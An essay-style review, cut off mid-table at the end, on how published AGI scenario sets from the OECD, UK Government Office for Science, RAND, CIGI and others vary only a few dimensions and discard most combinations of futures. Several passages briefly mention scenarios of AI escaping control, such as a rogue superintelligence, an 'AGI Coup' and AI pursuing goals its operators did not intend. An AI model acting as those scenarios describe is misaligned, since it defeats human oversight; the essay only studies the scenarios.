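# Underexplored AGI futures: why scenario exercises cover a narrow range and how to widen it

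## Forecasts, scenarios and the range of possible futures

Scenarios of artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe how AI that can do most of the mental work people do might arrive, and what would follow. Governments, international organisations, think tanks and AI researchers publish them, usually a handful at a time, to help people prepare for a technology whose course nobody can predict with much confidence. Many of these scenarios differ chiefly in how fast AI improves and who controls it. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) took two sharply divergent futures from the literature and judged that together they covered only a small portion of what advanced AI could plausibly bring. They made this judgement in passing and did not measure the portion, which would require a way to count futures and some agreement on what a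 scenario is for.

Scenario writing is much older than the worry about AGI. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s, and planners at the oil company Shell brought the method into business around 1970. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) recounts that Shell adapted quickly to the collapse of oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a collapse. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, so it deserves some caution.

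### Forecasts, scenarios and point predictions

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and then checked by staff, collects many forecasts about AGI. In a 2023 survey, for example, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and so an equal chance that this would happen later or never. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

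A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached, and a scenario set is the group of scenarios that one exercise publishes together. Forecasts can be scored against what happens. If AGI arrives in 2031, a forecaster who gave it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by then did better than one who gave it 10 per cent. A scenario without a probability cannot be scored this way, and it may be well worth writing even if nothing like it ever happens. Lempert and colleagues compare a single scenario to "a one-legged stool", useful only as part of a set that spans a wide range. They add that, in practice, a set usually has three or four scenarios.

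Recent official exercises follow this understanding. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios and does not assess their likelihood. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios.

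Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a point prediction, which is a single outcome or date presented or understood as what will happen. Stories about AI have to place events in some year, and a date in a story looks the same on the page as a date in a forecast. Readers are less likely to confuse the two when the story appears beside three others with different dates. When it circulates alone, or a news report quotes one date from it, only the authors' disclaimer guards against the mistake. Even specialists can mix the two up. Sarma and colleagues introduce *AI 2027*, a detailed, dated story from 2025 about AI taking over AI research, as a "scenario exercise", but in their next chapter they include it among "aggressive timeline forecasts". The mistake is understandable, since a separate timeline forecast accompanied the story.

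### AGI and takeoff

AGI is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition, but Koessler and Schuett point out in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) that no definition is generally accepted. Their own definition requires performance at or above human level on "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks, which is a looser standard than "most".

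Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap exists because these are different events. A system can exist in a laboratory well before firms use it widely, and firms can use it well before its effects appear in national statistics. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. But 69 years is a large gap to explain this way alone, and Sarma and colleagues also attribute it to the framing of the questions.

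Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer the term "transformative AI" because AI could change society enormously without reaching human-level cognition. They note that nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy despite having few economic uses. If they are right, a set of scenarios in which nothing important happens until AGI arrives leaves out a class of futures.

Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The words used to describe its speed also have different meanings, and Sarma and colleagues set out two usages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, calling decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, uses economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before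 it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy as a whole has ever had. The two measures diverge if AI improves quickly inside a laboratory while the outside economy carries on much as usual. A scenario set with a single axis from "slow" to "fast" can hide that case.

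### Deep uncertainty

Scenario writers justify their trade by appeal to a particular kind of ignorance. Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces affect one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
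3. how to value the possible outcomes.

All three kinds of disagreement arise with AGI. Researchers disagree about the model when they dispute whether AI that does AI research would set off a feedback loop or run into bottlenecks in hardware and data. On probabilities, Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured deliberation. Values can also differ among people who accept the same forecast. An official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh security against innovation quite differently.

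Under risk, by contrast, the probabilities are known. An insurer does not know which houses will burn but knows fairly well how many will. Standard decision analysis was designed for such cases. An analyst lists the possible actions, predicts the outcomes of each, weights the value of each outcome by its probability, and chooses the action with the highest average value. Suppose a retraining programme costs 1 unit and saves 10 if AI displaces workers on a large scale. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of that displacement exceeds 10 per cent. If one credible group estimates the chance at 2 per cent and another at 40, the programme is worth funding on the second estimate but not the first, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

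Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel hold in *Deep Uncertainty* that probabilities cannot be used to treat uncertainty about a model's structure, or cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. That seems too strong for a single person, who can always state a probability if pressed, as forecasters of AGI do all the time. Lempert and colleagues have a better argument, based on politics. They grant that one decision-maker might come to trust a particular estimate, but long-term policy involves many parties, and each has a motive to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. This is a bigger problem for a government than for an investor who answers only to herself.

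Some questions about AI are more uncertain than others. More data would help a good deal with some of the questions the Government Office for Science raises, such as whether AI keeps improving as developers add computing power, even though the Office writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data". Sarma and colleagues take a middle course that seems sensible. They find that trends such as the growth of computing power have real predictive value, but still advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around one date.

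### Counting futures

A dimension is an uncertain factor on which futures can differ, such as the speed of progress. The scenario space is the set of all possible combinations of values for the chosen dimensions. If each dimension has two values, *n* dimensions give 2ⁿ combinations.

Two dimensions with two values each give four combinations, so four stories can cover them all. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does this by crossing the advance of AI with the development of workers' skills. In "Supercharged Progress", AI makes exponential breakthroughs and people are widely ready to use it; the other three scenarios change one or both of these conditions. Hobbs and colleagues score their scenarios on nine capabilities, from language and creativity to vision and robotics. Even if each capability could only be high or low, there would be 512 combinations,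 and their four main stories would cover less than 1% of them.

| Scenario set | Dimensions | Combinations if each has two values | Main stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Government Office for Science, first edition | 5 | 32 | 5 |
| Government Office for Science, second edition | 6 | 64 | 5 |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 9 | 512 | 4 |

The table understates the problem by allowing only two values per dimension. The second British edition uses a scale from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 combinations of its six uncertainties, and the nine OECD indicators, also on a five-point scale, give nearly two million. But the table also overstates the problem, because many combinations are incoherent and omitting them loses nothing. For the first British set, the Government Office for Science checked 32 combinations for internal contradictions using morphological analysis, a method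 that lists many dimensions and rules out values that cannot go together. Thirteen combinations passed. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which left out eight coherent futures.

Four stories also allow at most seven two-valued dimensions to vary separately. A dimension that is either high (H) or low (L) in each story has sixteen possible patterns across the four. In two of them, HHHH and LLLL, the dimension never changes. The other fourteen form seven mirror-image pairs, such as HHLL and LLHH, and two dimensions with identical or mirrored patterns always change together. If there are nine dimensions, at least two must either stay constant or change in step with another. Scoring on a finer scale makes the dimensions less tightly linked, but a reader still has only four cases from which to work out which factor caused what. Adding a fifth story more than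 doubles the limit, from seven to fifteen.

### How a set can be narrow

A set of scenarios can vary along too few dimensions. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios for stress-testing policy, including a plateau in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications. It arranges them by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. Neither dimension covers whether the public accepts AI or whether the systems do what their owners intend. The individual stories may well differ on these points, but the arrangement doesn't ensure that they do.

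A scenario exercise can choose the right dimension and still cover too little of it. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement continue, though at varying rates. They name possible causes of a long stagnation, including tighter credit and public backlash, but choose not to develop that scenario. Hobbs and colleagues do include a stall, in which capabilities in 2030 are roughly where they were in October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends. Capabilities have risen since then. Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 estimate that leading systems could complete software tasks nearly five hours long about half the time, and the Government Office for Science gives 12 hours for February 2026. A stall is still possible, but it would now start from a higher level. Exercises can also leave out the middle of a range. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*,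 borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for discussions that swing between utopia and catastrophe and neglect the outcomes in between.

The kind of narrowness that is hardest to notice arises when dimensions always move together. In the first edition of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science assumed that more AI adoption meant more displaced workers, which ruled out a country that uses AI everywhere and keeps its people in work. Reviewers objected, and the second edition treats adoption and displacement separately. One of its five scenarios, "Augmented Growth", now combines solid adoption with comparatively little displacement, which adding more scenarios could not have achieved while the two were tied together.

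### What scenario sets are for

How much breadth a set of scenarios needs depends on its use. Some sets exist mainly to give people a shared vocabulary. Lempert and colleagues describe the Mont Fleur scenarios, written for South Africa as it debated the end of apartheid. Their names all evoked flight: "Ostrich" for a government that carried on as before, "Lame Duck" for a long and weak transition, "Icarus" for a majority government that promised more than it could deliver, and "Flamingos" for a coalition that rose slowly and together. People who had never read the scenarios could use the names in arguments. Forty scenarios would have been too many for this purpose. The Government Office for Science similarly wants departments to adopt its five scenarios as a common baseline.

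Other authors write scenarios to persuade. The Global Scenario Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, sorted the coming century into "Conventional Worlds", "Barbarization" and "Great Transition", and argued that only the last could reliably avoid disaster. The group was open about its aim. Still, anyone who writes scenarios to win an argument has a reason to leave out futures that would weaken it, and readers should consider this when judging the breadth of the set.

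For early warning, scenarios need to diverge soon and in ways someone can observe. If two scenarios look identical until 2029, planners can't tell before then which one is unfolding, even if the outcomes are very different. Sarma and colleagues suggest observable triggers for updating plans. For example, they suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research.

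Testing plans requires the widest range of scenarios, because a plan can fail in a future that nobody wrote down. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against them. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies work forward from imagined futures to the risks each one contains. Even a large set of scenarios can cover a narrow range. The United Nations' climate panel used six models to produce 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, but the report needed the consensus of the panel's members, and Lempert and colleagues note that it was not designed to yield any deeply unpleasant future. To test policy, they want computers to generate hundreds to millions of futures, as diverse as possible, and search them for cases in which a plan fails. The aim is a robust decision, which performs acceptably across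 many futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

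## What published AGI scenario sets vary and what they hold fixed

AGI scenario exercises often list more uncertainties than their finished stories explore. An exercise may begin with nine factors and end with four stories arranged on a single scale, from little progress to a great deal. Testing whether the field is narrow therefore requires two counts, one of the dimensions each exercise lists and one of the dimensions that separate its finished stories.

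Eight sets from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test. They are the OECD, British and World Economic Forum scenarios, *AI 2027*, and four others. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight geopolitical futures for RAND. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) presents five scenarios drawn from a March 2025 workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, developed through expert consultation and morphological analysis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a panel that the US-based Forecasting Research Institute questions about three speeds of progress.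 These speeds are answer options, but they function as scenarios.

| Publisher and authors | Date | Scenarios | Dimensions declared | What separates the finished scenarios | Held fixed, or without a dimension of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | 4, plus 8 variants | 9 capabilities | Overall level of capability | Politics and public opinion matter mainly through their effect on AI progress |
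| RAND, Pavel and colleagues | July 2025 | 8 | 2: centralisation of AGI development, and whom AGI favours | Both | AGI is possible and transformative |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Murphy and colleagues | November 2025 | 3 | 1: speed of progress to 2030 | Speed | No separate option for a stall |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office, Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2026 | 5 | 3: capability, controllability, number of leading developers | All three, though only a superintelligence escapes control | Adoption, public attitudes, wider politics |
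| UK Government Office for Science, second edition | 2026 | 5 | 6, including adoption and job displacement | Several, with adoption and displacement varying separately | British policy, which departments supply themselves |
| Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | 5 | 2 in the published arrangement: speed and concentration | Both, plus details of each story | Today's policy choices shape outcomes for decades |
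| World Economic Forum | 2026 | 4 | 2: AI's advance and workers' skills | Both | Who controls AI |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 1 story with 2 endings | None | Whether the leading US company slows down | AI automates AI research during a US-China race |

Five of the eight scenario sets have at most two stated dimensions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota state three, the Government Office for Science six, and Hobbs and colleagues nine. These three sets are evidence against the claim that AGI scenarios vary along only one or two dimensions. But the nine dimensions in Hobbs and colleagues are OECD capabilities that rise together in the main scenarios, so they behave much like one dimension. If we count only the dimensions on which the finished scenarios differ, the claim holds for six of the eight sets.

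That count is debatable, since the Centre for Future Generations' stories differ in ways their two-way arrangement doesn't show. The sample is also lopsided, because all eight sets come from institutions in Europe or North America. A set from Beijing or New Delhi might well hold other things fixed.

### The OECD's four scenarios to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues take their nine capabilities from indicators that the OECD developed with AI researchers and psychologists. On the five-point scale, 5 means roughly human-level performance. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The main scenarios have these scores for 2030:

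| Capability | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
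| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every score stays level or rises from left to right. A reader who knows only that progress "continues" can guess most of the column. Hobbs and colleagues intended this, and in the main scenarios they assume that the capabilities keep advancing at roughly their present rates relative to one another.

Their supplementary projections come even closer to a single dimension. They estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that AI could complete about half the time in mid-2030. This length had been doubling about every seven months. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

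*d*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) months.

Three of the scenarios differ only in *r*. Task length reaches 24 days in Progress Continues (*r* = 1), two days in Progress Slows (*r* = 1.3), and more than a month in Progress Accelerates (*r* = 0.9). With *r* at 0.9 and a first doubling of seven months, the doubling times add up to less than 70 months however many there are. The formula therefore implies tasks of unlimited length in under six years, which is a good reason to treat it as an illustration.

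The Progress Stalls scenario replaces the formula with a plateau at four hours, twice what AI systems could manage when Hobbs and colleagues made the estimate. According to a December 2025 estimate cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI had already passed four hours before the paper came out.

The paper also contains eight variants, two for each scenario, in which some capabilities get ahead of the others or fall behind:

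- Under Progress Stalls, "AI as a Narrow Tool" is better at problem solving in fields such as coding and mathematics, while "Simple AI Agents" are better at monitoring their own reasoning.
- Under Progress Slows, "Simple Robots" cope with changing physical surroundings, while "Socially-Limited AI" struggles with live interaction among several people.
- Under Progress Continues, "Forgetful AI" cannot durably learn new things on the job, while "Digital-Only AI" has very limited physical abilities.
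- Under Progress Accelerates, "Artificial General Intelligence" reaches 5 on every indicator, and "Superintelligence" goes beyond 5 on all but the two physical ones.

Some of these variants don't fit on a single line of progress. Forgetful AI scores higher than the AI in Progress Slows on creativity and vision but lower on social interaction, so neither is further along. A firm that wanted help with design would prefer the first, while one that wanted help with customers might prefer the second. Few readers will reach these variants, though, because each has only a short box and the OECD's web page for the paper mentions only the four main scenarios.

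Hobbs and colleagues give even less room to factors outside the technology. They name regulation, public opinion, the ownership of AI and geopolitical fragmentation, but discuss them mostly as things that could speed AI up or slow it down. They observe that a stall could come from public caution, or from technical limits while the public accepts AI and investors keep spending. A country would be very different to govern in each case, but the paper has no separate scenario for either. This may be partly because they selected the nine experts they interviewed for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. Beyond their OECD work, Hobbs and colleagues have since contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

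### RAND's eight geopolitical worlds

Pavel and colleagues started from politics. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the most consequential futures rather than the most likely. They organised the scenarios by whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by whom AGI favours.

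| | AGI favours the United States | AGI favours US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues fill every cell of this small grid, while the OECD's four stories fall far short of filling theirs. But in Pavel and colleagues' grid, centralisation is a condition that could shape events, while the balance of power is a result of them. The paper calls centralisation the "primary variable input" and acknowledges that the axes depend on each other. For example, if cheaper training lets many groups build AGI, a single country will find it harder to dominate.

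They take up further factors where these seem important to a particular world:

- the relationship between industry and government in creating AGI;
- the effect of AGI on citizens' well-being, including their jobs;
- whether AGI helps authoritarian or liberal governments more;
- how far states want global governance of AGI.

Even a single world rests on assumptions that could vary. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, and the United States comes out ahead. This outcome requires the United States to keep its lead in research and talent, AI to earn enough money to pay for further development, allies to cooperate in restricting chips, and developers to be able to control what they build. It also requires a technical lead to bring lasting power, although Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether a fast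 follower could gain the same benefits. If each of these five assumptions could hold or fail, this one world would have 32 versions. Pavel and colleagues discuss what would follow if some of the assumptions failed, so their text covers more possibilities than their grid.

The grid also obscures some outcomes. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth result, in which the United States and its adversaries all gain power over the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two columns because such gains tend to favour one side. That result could matter most to a reader in Brazil or Indonesia. They define a halt, the final column, as a case in which AGI has no impact on geopolitics, yet in Mushroom Cloud Computing the halt comes with a war.

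### The expert panel's three speeds

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel which of three descriptions will best match AI in 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Under rapid progress, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. Moderate progress falls between the two.

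*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, originally reported the experts' answer as a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the question had asked which scenario would best match reality, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. In the newer version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks 28 per cent of panelists will say reality is closest to slow progress and 23 per cent will say it is closest to rapid progress, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate progress.

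The change matters because an expected share of votes is not a probability. One expert may be sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose rapid progress. Another may see a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. Their expected shares are the same, but they have very different futures in mind.

Respondents choose the closest of the three descriptions, even if none fits the future they expect. Someone who expects AI to stop improving tomorrow has to choose slow progress, the same answer as someone who expects steady gains. Someone who expects AI to be brilliant at software engineering but write dull novels has to decide which counts for more. This keeps the survey short, but the institute can't tell these respondents apart from others who chose the same description. It still used the rapid scenario in its spring 2026 survey.

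The panel's other questions cover a wider range of topics. Wladawsky-Berger reports, for instance, that the experts expect AI to use 7 per cent of American electricity in 2030 and 12 per cent in 2040. They also expect 15 per cent of adults to use AI for companionship by 2030, up from 6 per cent, and 30 per cent by 2040. Widespread AI companionship could come with slow or rapid progress, so the panel's forecasts could support scenarios that its three speeds of progress don't distinguish.

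### Different dates, similar plots

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues report in their April 2026 RAND review that some leaders of AI laboratories expect it within one to four years. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments.

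The panel's dates assume the institute's strict definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A laboratory leader with a looser definition may therefore disagree with the panel by less than the dates suggest. The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, though combining two medians in this way is only approximate.

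Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among people who share a definition and look at the same data. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They add that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of what laboratory leaders say about imminent superintelligence.

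Despite the wide spread of dates for AGI, the OECD, British, Canadian and expert panel scenarios all look to 2030. If the median expert is right, they end about twenty years before AGI arrives, around 2050. The leading firms, the important chips and the main international rivalries could all be different by then. 2050 is as far from 2026 as 2002 is, and OpenAI did not exist until 2015. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider moving their date to 2027 or 2035, but write that this would "simply" shift the probabilities of the different capability levels. That may be nearly true over five years, but it ignores how much the rest of the world would change over twenty.

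In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI to three questions: whether current approaches can reach it, how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and how quickly capabilities grow during takeoff. The last two are again about pace, and none of the three is about who owns AI or what people want from it.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are limited by the assumption that investment and improvement continue. They don't develop a scenario of sustained stagnation, but they do sketch what it would change. Analysts would ask less about AGI dates and more about innovation policy, technological competitiveness and the economics of earlier technologies that went through hype and disappointment. These are reasonable subjects for scenarios, but an analyst who asks only when AGI will arrive has little reason to write them. Sarma and colleagues also want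 historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists to join the work, because current forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines.

### Assumptions that recur

Several assumptions recur across the sets, although none is universal. The most common is that a few developers, mostly American, lead the field. In *AI 2027* one American company is ahead, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota illustrate their two-actor case with one leading project each in the United States and China. They also allow for ten or more companies with similar abilities, but mainly in their stall scenario. RAND's "Wild Frontier" departs further from this assumption, because the spread of AGI weakens both the United States and its adversaries.

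A closely related assumption in some sets is a race between the United States and China. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint project with RAND, all start from this race but disagree about what it would do. One of them, by Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make the strategic balance more stable. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) goes further and adopts one country's viewpoint. Participants in its exercises face an acute crisis for American security, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The World Economic Forum and OECD sets organise their scenarios without such a race. In RAND's "Corked Bottle", several competitors approach AGI and its development halts.

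Both assumptions are reasonable, since American companies lead and the two governments compete. But when every scenario shares an assumption, none of them tests how a plan would fare if that assumption were wrong. A government that relies on access to American models, for instance, would learn nothing about the risk of losing that access from eight scenarios in which American firms stay ahead and keep selling.

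Published scenarios vary less in their technical assumptions. In most sets, they differ in whether today's approach, which trains large general-purpose models with ever more computing power, speeds up, slows down or stops working. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted were also unsure whether general-purpose systems would dominate or specialised ones would prove more effective, and thought a mixture was plausible. None of the four main scenarios centres on this question, and "AI as a Narrow Tool" comes closest among the variants. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise mention designs that could give advice without gaining wider autonomy, but do not build a scenario around them.

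A scenario set can treat AGI as a brief stage. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skip the AGI level when choosing their five scenarios, arguing that many fast copies of a human-level system would soon produce superintelligence. But in RAND's "Cold War 2", two rivals hold roughly equal AGI and keep competing. Whether human-level AI would be a brief transition or last for years is very uncertain, and a reader of either set alone would take the answer as given.

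Control also tends to vary with capability. The only clearly uncontrollable system in the Canadian set is the superintelligence in "Rogue ASI". Cass-Beggs and da Mota reason that less capable systems are easier to control and that people will adopt controllable ones more widely. Their reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out a future in which mediocre, unreliable AI spreads because it is cheap. They come close to describing such a future when they warn that firms and governments may adopt systems they know to be unreliable if they fear their competitors will.

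Ordinary people appear mostly as workers, or as a public whose mood speeds AI up or slows it down. The World Economic Forum and British sets do vary how those workers fare. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list several variables they mostly left out, including public attitudes, the balance of power between governments and companies, and the competence of public administration. They invite readers to change these and write their own scenarios.

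## How scenario-building procedures discard most combinations

Every scenario exercise has to discard some futures, because there are far more combinations than anyone can write up. Some of the discarded combinations contradict themselves, so leaving them out loses nothing. The group ranked others low, merged them with something else or voted for an alternative. A reader who sees only the finished scenarios can't tell why a particular combination was left out.

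### Two axes and four stories

The two-axis method is the simplest way to get from many factors to a few stories. A team that uses it usually works in four steps:

1. List the drivers, meaning the forces that could shape the future in question.
2. Score each driver for importance and for uncertainty.
3. Keep two drivers that score high on both, and describe two extremes for each.
4. Cross the two drivers and write one story for each quadrant.

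The World Economic Forum's four scenarios for jobs have this shape.

Four stories cover a two-by-two grid completely, so all the loss happens in step 3. Drivers that the team considers important but predictable become background shared by every story. Those it considers uncertain but minor drop out or supply minor details. Each story still has to say something about the driver that came third, so the writer picks whatever suits the quadrant. Suppose a team keeps AI capability and concentration of ownership, and public trust comes third. The writer may well make people trusting where AI is weak and widely owned, and hostile where it is strong and concentrated. Nobody has argued that trust must follow the other two drivers, but no story now shows strong, concentrated AI that people trust. With four leftover drivers of two values each, every quadrant holds 16 possible worlds and its story describes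 one, so the four stories leave out 60 of the 64 combinations.

Ranking by average score also favours drivers that everybody finds fairly important over drivers people disagree about. A driver that ten people all rate 6 out of 10 beats one that four people rate 10 and six rate 3, which averages 5.8. Yet disagreement about what matters is a large part of deep uncertainty. The uncertainty score can also mislead, because it measures how unsure the team feels. An overconfident team will treat a real uncertainty as background, so no scenario will test it.

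Defenders of the method reply that people use scenarios when there are only four and they are memorable. A minister can remember four names and how the scenarios differ, and a team can produce them in a workshop or two. Thirty scenarios are no help in testing plans if nobody reads them. This is a good argument for publishing four scenarios but a weaker one for considering only four combinations, because a team could examine many and then publish four. The third driver is also easy to check, since the team can reverse it in each scenario and see whether the plan still works.

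### From 27 uncertainties to five British scenarios

The first edition of the British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), began with 27 "sub-uncertainties", from limits on computing power to public sentiment. Staff sorted these into five groups: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Taking two extremes for each group gave 32 combinations. A consistency check reduced these to 13, and an expert vote reduced them to five.

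Clustering removed far more combinations than the later cut from 32 to five. With two values each, 27 uncertainties give 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million, and clustering reduced these to 32 before anyone had checked any for consistency. Many of the 134 million would have been incoherent or barely distinguishable, and nobody could have gone through them by hand. But clustering also fixes which factors move together. The access axis, for example, combines ownership by big technology companies with heavy investment in each model at one end, and start-ups and open-source developers with low investment at the other. A rich company that spends heavily on a model and then gives it away fits neither end. In its second edition, the Government Office for Science names Meta as having released some of the most capable American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

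The use axis has a similar problem. Its high end includes positive public feeling about AI and its low end negative feeling, so people who use AI every day and resent it fit neither. Even so, the second edition's "Transformation Economy" combines near-universal adoption with large protests. The Government Office for Science called its paired extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification" and restored detail when it wrote the stories. The clusters therefore limited which combinations reached the vote more than they limited what the final stories could mention.

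To check consistency, the Office tested each extreme against every extreme on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four pairings of extremes, so the check needs only 40 judgements. Rejecting one pairing removes eight of the 32 full combinations, so a single hasty judgement can wrongly discard a quarter of them. The methodology chapter gives the totals but doesn't list the rejected pairings or the eight combinations that lost the vote, so an outsider can't check either step.

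The Office also deliberately left out largely benign futures. Its scenarios include no new British policy, and most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would require some. That is a fair reason, but the omission makes the scenarios a poor way to identify policies that would spoil a future that was going well.

Some assumptions never became axes. The first edition treats it as fairly certain that a few companies will stay at or near the frontier (the most capable AI of the day) and would quickly catch up with any open-source advance. The second edition suggests that departments test this assumption with a shock in which the big companies don't catch up. A department that runs this test recovers some of what the axes left out.

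### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science says the second edition uses the same methodology as the first, but it describes the elimination of combinations only for the original set. It does not report how many of the 64 new combinations were coherent, and it reports no second vote. An annex matches four of the new scenarios to earlier ones, and "Augmented Growth" replaces the fifth earlier scenario. The new set looks more like a revision of the five existing scenarios than a fresh selection from the 64 combinations.

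The Office groups the new scenarios by capability. Progress slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. The first edition had two scenarios at the highest capability score, one with open and unsafe systems that were little used and one with tightly controlled and fairly safe systems that were everywhere. The Office merged them because both dealt with AI that pursues goals its operators didn't intend. It also lowered the capability score of its open-access scenario, now called "Open Frontier", from 3 to 1, so that it would represent a slowdown.

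Each change has a sensible explanation, but together they removed highly capable open AI from the set. The first edition combined wide access with both middling and very high capability, whereas the second includes wide access only when progress slows.

### Nine parameters and thirteen left behind

The Centre for Future Generations chose morphological analysis because it could handle more than two axes. Its team first identified 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. It then kept nine, each a yes-or-no question about whether the world would contain:

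- AI agents that reliably do multi-step tasks common in low- and average-paid jobs;
- AI that makes AI research at least three times faster;
- guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse;
- a way to give AI its developer's goals that still works when people can no longer judge its output;
- an American lead over China of less than a year;
- a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors;
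- powerful open-weight models;
- an escalating, state-backed race between the United States and China;
- a binding safety agreement that covers at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China.

The Centre set other parameters aside as "upstream" if they mattered mainly through their effect on something else, or "downstream" if they mainly resulted from something else. Its tables list these thirteen, which with the core nine account for 22 of the original 25:

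| Parameter set aside | What would count as "yes" | The Centre's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | | |
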